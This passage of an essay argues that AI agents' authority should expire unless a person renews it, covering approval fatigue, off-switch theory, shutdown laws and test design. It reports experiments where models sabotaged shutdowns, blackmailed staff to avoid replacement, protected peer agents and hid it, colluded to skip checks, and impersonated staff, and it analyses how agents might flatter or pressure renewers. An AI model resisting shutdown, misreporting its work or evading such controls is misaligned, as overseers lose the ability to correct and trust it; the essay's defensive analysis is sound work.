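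Later that year James Petrie proposed a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. The chip would stay disabled unless it held an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie judged from public documents that Nvidia's H100 chip already had the necessary security features. He warned that someone with physical access to a chip could defeat the check, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult. In 2025 Petrie, Aarne and others proposed a separate processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that would monitor how the chip is used.

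Nvidia has opposed built-in off switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would help hackers and hostile actors. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built optional software to show which country its chips are in. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Nvidia product, the Open Agent Safety Platform. It confines each agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine runs from separate hardware, which would be harder for an agent to tamper with than a supervisor on its own machine. But the quarantine depends on detecting the attempt, whereas an operating licence expires even if nothing is detected.

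A chip licence is a poor way to supervise one agent. A single chip may serve many customers' agents at once, and its security module can't detect which of them has lost its owner's approval. One missed renewal would stop them all, which is a common-cause failure. A licence would probably have to last weeks or months to avoid constant disruption, and that is far too long to limit what an agent does in an afternoon. Licences are better suited to disabling stolen chips, or a data centre that its owner no longer controls.

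### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, and it plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, short-lived ones where possible. For higher-risk work, it calls for named people responsible for the agents, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. It says organisations should also be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their network access and communication with the model.

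The advice also grades network access, as Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It can reach nothing outside its sandbox, and the model runs inside.

The NCSC's recommended starting point is to deny all access and then allow only what the task needs.

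These measures amount to a kill switch and one partial default stop, short-lived credentials. The credentials expire by themselves, but a program can usually renew them, and neither Heaton nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions requiring a person to do it. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says that someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting", but a kill switch helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

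### How many people it takes

Short renewal intervals require a lot of staff. Suppose a thousand agents each need renewal every 15 minutes, and each renewal takes a person 30 seconds. That makes 4,000 renewals an hour, enough work for 33 people working continuously. Covering nights and weekends would take about 160 people working 35 hours a week, before allowing for breaks and holidays. Between renewals, an agent that makes 30 tool calls a minute would make 450 calls, each a single use of a program or service, such as opening a file or sending an email.

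| Time between renewals | Tool calls per agent between renewals | Renewals an hour for 1,000 agents | People needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 150 | 12,000 | 100 |
| 15 minutes | 450 | 4,000 | 33 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 14,400 | 125 | 1 |

Thirty seconds is also far too short for a review, since at 15 tool calls a second the person would have 450 to judge. At five seconds a call, that would take more than 37 minutes, so one person couldn't keep up with even one agent. The NCSC and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had already warned in the spring that faults are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Whoever renews an agent's authority therefore has to rely on a summary, a sample or an automatic check,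 and decide only whether the work should continue.

A company could let one person renew the authority of 50 agents at once. A thousand agents whose authority expires every 15 minutes would then need only 80 renewals an hour, or about 40 minutes' work. But one careless approval would extend the authority of 50 agents, and one missed renewal would stop all 50.

As on a train, the renewal interval also has to be shorter than the time harm takes to develop. An agent can delete a database in a single call, and no interval is short enough to prevent that. A service that holds something irreplaceable therefore needs to refuse such calls or require a person's approval for them.

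### Renewing by time, actions, spending or task

The payment agent's permission runs out after a set time or a set amount of spending. A designer could also make it run out after a set number of actions or when the task ends.

| Renewal is due after | What it limits well | Harm still possible before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A set time | Agents that everyone has forgotten | A fast agent takes thousands of actions |
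| A number of actions | Fast agents | One action deletes a database, or starts a script that does the work of a thousand |
| An amount of spending | Financial loss | The agent deletes or leaks data, which costs nothing |
| The end of a task | Work that nobody asked for | The task never finishes, or is so vague that almost anything is part of it |

A limit on the number of actions, such as Parakhin's, depends on which actions the designer counts. Counting only changes and purchases can miss damage done by an agent that only reads, as Heaton explains. If the agent can see private data, take in outside content and connect to the internet, instructions on a hostile web page can make the agent leak that data by including it in the next address it visits.

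Spending limits should count money when the agent commits to spending it, because an agent that places orders on 30 days' credit could otherwise run up a large bill before the first payment. The bank or a proxy should keep this total, not the agent.

Using several limits together takes little extra effort. The clerk could authorise the payment agent to pay May's supplier invoices until 5 p.m., up to 200 payments and £20,000. Naming the task lets the clerk see what they are approving, and the other limits apply if the task goes on longer than anyone expected.

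### How carefully people approve agents' requests

A click on a "renew" button doesn't by itself show that a person clicked it. A good login system can confirm that a particular person was there, but not that they read the summary, understood it or still want the work done. Train drivers can answer a vigilance device while drowsy or by reflex, and users of coding agents seem to develop similar habits.

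Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

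Neither percentage shows carelessness by itself, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The software blog Hyrax describes a more informative test, in which Anthropic showed testers 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that classifies commands as safe or dangerous blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did no worse in long sessions.

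Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify replacing most human approvals with the classifier. Testers may also read less carefully than people protecting their own files, so the 13.6% may be too low for real work. These doubts weaken the evidence of a decline during a session less, since they apply to both the beginning and the end of the session. In the staffing example, a person renewing an agent every 30 seconds would reach 50 approvals in 25 minutes.

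Users seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a job, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they changed their minds or want a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

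### How long agents work between interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in one turn, from a user's instruction until the agent stops. The turn lengths are seven-day averages across all interactive use of Claude Code. The study as a whole drew on millions of interactions across Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

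The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the study, so most turns end long before a 15-minute renewal would be due. The 99.9th-percentile turn, however, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Some users also approve commands during a turn, so the time between human interventions can be shorter than the turn itself.

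The same study found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and jc-aiwiki's summary puts the share above 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They apparently approve fewer steps in advance and watch for trouble instead, which works only while they are watching. The approval figures cover people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged several sessions a day and may not be typical.

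Interactive sessions also leave out the agents that most need a default stop, those nobody is watching. A customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. With 15-minute renewals, somebody would have had to approve it 27 more times. People would soon write a script to do that. A single permission for the night's task, with limits on which files the agent could change, would be more realistic.

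The results suggest letting an automatic check handle individual commands and asking people less often about larger questions, such as whether the task should continue and within what limits. A company can measure whether its staff take those questions seriously by planting renewal requests that they should refuse and counting how many they approve. This is a proof test of the human part of the system, and it needs to be repeated like any other proof test.

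### An act the agent can't perform

If an agent can renew its own authority, a renewal shows only that the agent is still running, as an ordinary heartbeat signal would. An agent that can use a web browser can click a "renew" button, and one that can read its owner's email can copy a code sent there. An agent told to finish a job may do this because it treats the expired permission as an obstacle, even if it isn't trying to escape control.

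A first step is to give each agent its own identity, as the NCSC recommends, because an agent that works under its owner's account has all the owner's powers, possibly including the power to renew its authority. Renewal should then require something outside the agent's reach, such as a small hardware key that is plugged into a device the agent can't use and produces a signature only when somebody touches it. The signature should cover the agent's name, the task, the limits and the expiry time, so nobody can reuse it for another agent or a longer period.

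The service that checks the signature should also run outside the agent's sandbox. The NCSC warns that agents can discover weaknesses in their own technical controls, and Heaton concludes that one layer of sandboxing isn't enough where the stakes are high.

Even a good hardware key proves only that somebody touched it. The agent may still influence that person, for example by writing a summary that leaves out its mistakes. The renewal screen should therefore take its facts from the records of the bank and other services, such as how many payments the agent has made and which of its requests those services refused. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and doing nothing should have the same effect as refusing.

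### When nobody notices a problem

The main argument for human renewal is that it can stop an agent when nobody has noticed anything wrong. An agent whose owner left last month loses its authority at the next expiry, even if everyone has forgotten it. In an NCSC statement on recent incidents, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse gave a related warning that detection after the event won't be enough.

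Requiring people to renew an agent's authority is much better at stopping agents that nobody is thinking about than agents whose owners want them running and don't know what they are doing. From July 11 to 13, 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. July 11 was a Saturday, so a rule requiring a person to renew the agents' authority every hour might have stopped them because nobody was at work. But staff who expected a test to run all weekend would probably have arranged a longer permission or kept renewing it.

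### Objections to human renewal

People will miss renewals, and useful services will stop. If staff miss one renewal in 100, a thousand agents on 15-minute renewals will have 40 false trips an hour. A deputy who also misses one in 100 would cut that to one every two and a half hours if the two people's misses were independent, which they aren't when both are in the same meeting. Longer intervals and early warnings also help. For an agent that can only do minor, reversible damage, the remaining interruptions may do more harm than the renewals prevent. Such an agent could have a permission that lasts a month, which would still stop it if people forgot about it.

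Renewal also gives attackers a new target. Someone who blocks the renewal service can stop every agent that depends on it, and someone who steals a renewal key can keep a compromised agent running. Any central login system carries similar risks, but human renewal also gives attackers a reason to strike when few people can respond, such as on a holiday. A company can reduce the damage by giving each group of agents its own keys and keeping a second way to renew. A thief with one key could then extend only that group's authority, within the limits that the services enforce.

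The objection about copies is harder to answer because expiry affects only systems that check it. If an agent copies itself to a rented server and uses a model running there, the copy can keep working after the owner stops renewing its authority. Blycha and colleagues say that AI models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to data centres. Reid and colleagues describe a related loss of control in ordinary use. A company can govern every agent in its own systems, but not every agent involved when its agents work with those of other organisations. On the open internet, no central authority governs them all.

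Renewal still limits what an escaped copy can do, because the copy loses access to the company's bank account and files when its credentials expire. But the copy can keep running and using accounts it has opened elsewhere, so a company shouldn't rely on renewal to contain an agent that can escape. Containment depends on preventing the agent from copying itself, through network limits and protection of the model's files.

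Critics can also argue that people will give most approvals without real review, and the 97% figure partly supports this. Even such an approval catches forgotten agents, because it requires someone to be on duty and to know that the agent exists. It becomes harmful when managers treat it as evidence of careful supervision and remove other protection. The renewal record should therefore document only that a named person extended the permission, unless tests with planted bad renewals show that staff refuse them.

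### Agents that shouldn't stop suddenly

Some agents do harm by stopping in the middle of a job. An agent moving a shop's customer records to a new database could leave half of them in the old one, causing the shop's website to lose orders. A trading agent might stop after buying shares but before making the second trade that protects the company if the share price falls. If an agent that adjusts the cooling in a data center stops on a cool morning, the computers may overheat as the day warms up because the settings no longer change.

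These agents need a safe state, as a crane does. For the cooling agent, that probably means handing over to an ordinary thermostat. For the trading agent, it may mean handing over to a person on call who can complete or reverse the trade. A company without such an arrangement shouldn't respond by giving the agent permanent authority, because the agent can also stop when its software crashes or its model's provider has an outage.

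Authority can also shrink in stages. The next table shows one possible sequence for the agent that moves customer records. The times are illustrative.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes before expiry | The system alerts the person on duty and a deputy |
| Expiry | The agent can finish the current batch of records but can't start another |
| 10 minutes after | Its permission to change records ends, and ordinary software reverses any unfinished batch |
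| 20 minutes after | It can reach only its model's service, and uses the time to write a report of where it stopped |
| 30 minutes after | The supervisor ends the process and saves the report |

Conventional software does the reversing because the company can write and test it beforehand, and it still works if the agent is the problem. The agent's network access is reduced soon after its permission to change records ends, since an agent that can read customer data and reach the internet could still leak that data. A late approval shouldn't restart the agent automatically. As with a latched trip, someone should check the records and then grant a new permission.

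The stages give the agent extra time. At 30 tool calls a minute, it could make 300 calls in the ten minutes before its permission to change records ends. That risk is reasonable when the most likely reason for a missed renewal is that someone was away, for example at lunch. If there is evidence that the agent is misbehaving, staff should use the kill switch and deal with the half-moved records afterwards.

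Claude Code's auto mode reduces authority in a simpler way. If its classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Work can then continue, but only if someone is there to answer. The designer of an agent that works overnight has to decide what it does when nobody answers, and it is usually safer for the agent to save its work and stop.

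## Testing how an AI agent responds to an expiring authority

Unlike a spring-return valve, an AI agent can plan around its own shutdown. Suppose the payment agent is halfway through May's invoices at 4:50 p.m. and its permission ends at 5. A capable model can work out that the job will stay unfinished unless somebody renews the permission, and choose steps that make renewal more likely. A test therefore has to cover the agent's behaviour as well as the equipment that stops it.

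### The theory of the off switch

Researchers first studied this problem for kill switches. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist shutdown. They looked for a goal that would make an agent stop safely when somebody pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent also had to build the same behaviour into any new system it created. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four researchers worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2014) and acknowledged that no proposal had yet met all the requirements.

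One proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being stopped. Suppose an agent expects to score 80 if it carries on and 0 if somebody presses the stop button. The designer adds 80 to its score whenever the button stops it, so it has no reason to block the button or press it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to preserve the button even if it can modify itself. Compensation alone doesn't achieve this, because an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button. Requiring a human to renew the agent's authority avoids that weakness, since a broken link stops the agent. But the compensation would have to cover expiry too, or an agent that was indifferent to the button would still pursue renewals.

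*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is unsure how good its actions are for a person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Suppose the payment agent has an invoice that it estimates is 70% likely to be genuine. Paying the invoice is worth 5 to the company if it is genuine and costs 8 if it is fraudulent.

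- Paying without asking is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

The agent does best by waiting, because the person blocks the payment only when it would do harm. This depends on the agent caring only about the company's benefit and being unsure what will serve it, and on the person judging well. If the person is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, in either direction, waiting is worth 3.5 − 5.9*e*, and the agent should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 41% of the time. For an agent that is 99% sure the invoice is genuine, that limit falls to 1.6%.

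A missed renewal has the same effect as a wrong refusal. If the person never misjudges an invoice but misses 2% of renewals, the agent that is 99% sure would conclude that paying without permission is better for the company. Overconfident agents are therefore a particular problem for a system that stops them whenever someone misses a renewal.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and argues that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where information is limited, as it usually is for someone who renews an agent's authority after reading a summary. An agent that shares the company's goal and trusts the person's judgement should want the summary to be complete, because a well-informed person makes fewer mistakes. If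 the agent expects the person to wrongly refuse renewal, it has a reason to leave things out.

### What changes when silence stops the agent

The agent in the next table is no longer assumed to share its owner's goal. It scores 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. The messages are stop commands under a kill switch and renewals under human renewal.

| Situation | Kill switch | Human renewal |
|---|---|---|
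| Person wants it to stop; messages arrive | 0 | 0 |
| Person wants it to stop; messages fail | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants it to continue; messages arrive | 1 | 1 |
| Person wants it to continue; messages fail | 1 | 0 |
| Person is away or has forgotten the agent | 1 | 0 |

A failed message can only help an agent keep its authority under a kill switch, but can only hurt it when a person must renew that authority, so under renewal the agent has no reason to interfere with genuine messages. It could gain by changing the person's mind, locating them if they are absent, finding someone more willing to renew, or forging a renewal. It could also tamper with the check that enforces the expiry, if it can access that check.

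An agent can benefit from hiding mistakes under both designs, since nobody presses a stop button without a reason. But when permission expires, the agent's account of its own work can affect every renewal decision. Suppose a clerk with full information would renew the agent's permission 80% of the time, and a flattering summary raises this to 95%. If the agent needs six renewals in a day and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting all six rises from 26% to 74%. Frequent renewals also give the agent more chances to learn what persuades a particular clerk.

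Checking the summaries reduces the agent's incentive to write flattering ones. If staff compare each summary with the bank's records and refuse renewal when they find it false, flattery no longer improves the agent's chance of renewal once staff catch about 16% of false summaries, because 0.95 × 0.84 is roughly 0.8.

These payoffs assume that the agent values work it could do after its current permission expires, understands how renewal works, and does not value honesty or its owner's wishes for their own sake. An agent that cares only about the next four hours has no reason to seek renewal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) considers an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into stopping it. If a human must renew its permission, the agent could wait for the permission to expire, though it might still misbehave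 if it wanted to stop sooner.

A language model's behaviour comes from its training and prompt, not from an explicit score like this one that someone has written into it. The table therefore shows only which actions would score best, and we need experiments to find out what models do.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems one after another. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later questions.

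Palisade's first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, described OpenAI models that sometimes got round the shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) later reported similar behaviour in Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates of up to 97%. The rates depended on the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow the shutdown.

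According to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained the results better than self-preservation did. The models were told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it might not have been clear which instruction took priority. DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* also cites reasoning in which Gemini considered whether the set-up was a trick, or whether the real puzzle was to get past the shutdown and finish the maths.

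Palisade's best answer is its tests with a clearer instruction, which told models to allow the shutdown even if their tasks were unfinished and gave this priority over every other instruction. News Ghana reports that several still resisted. Grok 4's resistance rate fell from 92.6% to 72%, then rose to 97% when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, which normally carries more authority. Ambiguity about priorities can explain the fall but not the remaining 72%. However, a model might also resist because it took the exercise for a puzzle, and the experiment can't rule this out.

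*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve other models in the study could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The experiments therefore show that some models interfered with a shutdown under some prompts, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do so at work. The DeepMind researchers accept that the behaviour is a legitimate concern whatever its cause, because a user can't foresee every situation instructions need to cover. A payment agent that misunderstands an expiry can do as much damage as one that resists it. The cause still affects the remedy, because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding.

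Anthropic ran an experiment closer to the problem of renewal, since the agents could pressure the people who decided their future. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Anthropic gave 16 models the job of email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless goal and access to the company's messages. In some runs, models tried to blackmail staff to avoid replacement. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 did so about 84% of the time in one such test. Gentler ways of avoiding replacement weren't available in that test, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, where an agent can ask not to be replaced.

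### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

Later experiments tested whether an agent would protect another agent. This matters because some companies are starting to have one agent supervise others, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that disabled shutdown processes and pretended to be better aligned than they were after learning only that they had worked with another agent before. Nobody had told them to protect it. Rates of such behavior reached 99% for some cooperative partners.

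*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compares four models' decisions about their own shutdown with and without information about a peer. That information raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Because nothing else changed, the comparison is better evidence of the information's effect than a single high rate would be. A test of one agent alone could therefore miss most of its self-preserving behavior.

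*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, which Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published on September 23, 2026, tested 17 models, the most of any of these studies. According to Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs, against 8.4% in control experiments. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the agents no job to finish and asked them only to explore their surroundings. An unfinished task therefore can't explain the interference, though it might in Palisade's experiment.

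| Condition | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents take part | Rose |
| The shutdown is harder to reverse | Rose |
| Instructions forbid interference | Fell, but did not disappear |
| The agents don't know the one facing shutdown | Fell |
| The surroundings present shutdown as routine | Fell considerably |
| The agents have an unrelated task | Almost disappeared |
| The agents' task itself triggers the shutdown | Rose again |

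Several of these results are encouraging for renewal by humans. Expiry is routine by design, and it is easy to reverse because an agent that saves its work can resume when given a new permission. Most working agents also have a task unrelated to shutdown. Agents are a poor choice for reviewing other agents' renewals, because that task is related to shutdown and their decisions can end the other agents' authority. These inferences need testing, because the study measured reactions to a shutdown, not to an expiring permission. Agents with nothing to do but look around also differ from most agents at work. Financial Express notes that the study doesn't show that AI systems would resist a real shutdown.

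### Whether agents ask honestly

An agent's request for renewal can be misleading even if every statement in it is true, for example if it omits a failed payment. According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, some models in the September study discussed how to hide their interference to avoid setting off alerts.

In an experiment described in Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang tested what agents do when they can't provide required evidence. Pairs of agents did ten tasks and then judged each other's work, earning a shared bonus for every correct verdict. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after checking the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could send only 1,000 per turn, so following the rules meant rejecting good work and losing the bonus. Across ten models,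 the pairs colluded to break the rule in 94% of sequences, and both agents broke it in 66% of all rounds.

The agents had solved 85–94% of the tasks correctly, so most of the approvals were probably correct. But the approvals were not evidence that anything had been checked, because no agent had seen a full log. If a renewal form requires more evidence than an agent can supply, the agent may likewise fill in every field without having done the checks.

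Agents also make false statements to people. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in October 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and never to give up. Around 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Epoch's staff opened a line for messages from the agents and received 487 in three hours, including some from agents that claimed to be Epoch employees or auditors entitled to the data. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not verified this. Although the instructions encouraged extreme persistence, the messages resembled renewal requests because they asked the people who controlled access to grant it.

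### What a test should measure

The experiments above tested shutdowns, replacement, judgements of other agents' work or requests for access. Of the tests of expiring authority described earlier, Deochake's 49-agent test measured whether authority ended on time, but not whether the agents tried to prolong it. Santos-Grueiro came closer to measuring that by testing whether models respected a withdrawn approval. A test of human renewal has to combine these two measurements and also examine how the agent deals with people.

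Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" that covers the first part. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. For a renewal system, the tester lets the permission expire instead of ordering the agent to stop. The next table adds the other measurements, using the payment agent as an example.

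| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Actions after expiry | Count payments, file changes and messages that take effect after the permission ends, including those from sub-agents and queued jobs |
| Attempts to continue | Count the requests that services refuse, and any attempt to reach the renewal key or use another account |
| Changes before expiry | Compare the last 15 minutes with earlier work, looking for larger payments, new sub-agents and jobs scheduled for later |
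| Honesty of requests | Plant known mistakes and compare each request with the bank's records |
| Pressure on people | Record repeated requests, invented deadlines and approaches to a second person after a refusal |
| Effect on decisions | Show some staff only the records and others the records plus the agent's summary, then compare how many bad renewals each group approves |
| Needless stopping | Count sound jobs that the agent abandons or describes as faulty |

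An agent's attempts to use expired authority matter even when the bank refuses them all, because the next service may have a weaker check. Needless stopping also matters, because an agent can avoid every false claim by reporting that all its work is doubtful, and a clerk would soon ignore its reports.

A test of honesty needs a control group, because agents also make innocent mistakes in reports. The tester can plant the same double payment in two sets of runs. In the first set, the clerk uses the agent's report to decide whether to renew the agent's permission. In the second, the permission already covers the whole job and the agent knows that the report is only for the files. If the agent omits the double payment from 40 of 200 reports in the first set (20%) and 12 of 200 in the second (6%), the prospect of renewal appears to add 14 percentage points to the omission rate, with a 95% confidence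 interval of roughly 8 to 20. The 6% is ordinary unreliability, which the company also needs to fix.

The dispute over Palisade's results is a reason to vary the instructions as well. One version should state plainly that the agent must stop when its permission ends, even if the task is unfinished. Another should use the wording the company already uses in service, since the agent will act on that. In some runs, the tester should make the required evidence unavailable to see whether the agent reports that it couldn't complete the form. The tester should also run the agents in the same teams they work in.

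If an agent shows no interference in 300 independent renewals, its true interference rate could still be as high as about 1%. A fleet of 1,000 agents with four-hour permissions needs 6,000 renewals a day, so a 1% rate would mean 60 cases of interference daily.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Requiring a person to renew permissions partly solves this, because permissions then lapse in normal use and an agent can't easily tell a planned lapse from a forgotten one. Once a company has a safe way to hand over the work, it can let a few real permissions expire each week and examine what the agents did in the hour before and the hour after. It should repeat all the tests whenever it changes the model, since models that behave similarly when tested alone can react very differently when other agents are present, as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash did.

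## Checking the design against AI shutdown laws and bills

A company that lets a few real permissions expire each week is probably doing more than any AI shutdown law would require. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have concentrated on kill switches. The test for each law or bill is whether it requires that somebody be able to stop the system or that the system stop unless somebody acts.

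The EU's AI Act is law, but its provision on stopping AI systems doesn't apply yet. The most detailed American text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9917. Members of Congress have also introduced an AI Emergency Button Act and a Stop Rogue AI Act. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered and received advice on a state law.

| Text | Must somebody be able to stop it? | Must it stop unless somebody acts? | Status in December 2026 |
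|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | No, apart from a narrow rule on biometric matches | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order it | No | House bill, introduced July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Yes, and the company would decide when | Not as its sponsor describes it | Fast-track attempt blocked September 16 |
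| Stop Rogue AI Act | Left to future standards | Left to future standards | House bill, introduced September 15 |
| California executive order | No; it commissioned advice on the question | No | Signed September 18; advice delivered in November |
| California recommendations | Yes, and the state could order it | Not in the published summaries | Not binding; needs legislation |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win large majorities from both parties after the November elections. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

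### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that cut the current to the scrapyard crane's magnet would not meet this requirement, because the crane would drop its load. However, a button that does stop the system safely would satisfy this wording even if nobody is there to press it.

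The same article has one rule that blocks an action by default. If a system identifies somebody from a distance, for example by their face, its user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule blocks individual decisions but doesn't shut down the system. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

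These duties cover listed uses such as screening job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for those uses to December 2, 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

### Who could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act

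The American bill would cover a company that offers an AI system to others if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring such companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

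The Secretary could order a company to use those means. The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. The other kinds can occur before any such harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, or pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

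None of these counts if it happens in structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test of OpenAI's agents, so the company could have argued that the bill didn't apply. The Secretary could have replied that a test ends once the agents break out of it. The bill partly supports that reply, because it defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define other structured testing. The bill might also not apply to an unreleased model, because it covers companies that make the technology available to others and earn money from it.

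Timing is a bigger weakness. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so OpenAI's deadline would have been August 4. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but would still need to learn of the attack, identify the system, consult two other officials and issue the order. The order could therefore have come weeks after the attack ended.

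The bill specifies the effect of official inaction in only one place. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days of the request, the request fails. A system under an order therefore stays stopped if the Secretary does nothing, but a system keeps running if no order is ever issued.

The bill also fails to set a condition for ending a shutdown, though it requires the company to preserve the model and its records and the Secretary to verify the shutdown. After a latched industrial trip, somebody has to find the cause before resetting the system. Congress could write the same condition into the bill.

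### Who would want to press the button

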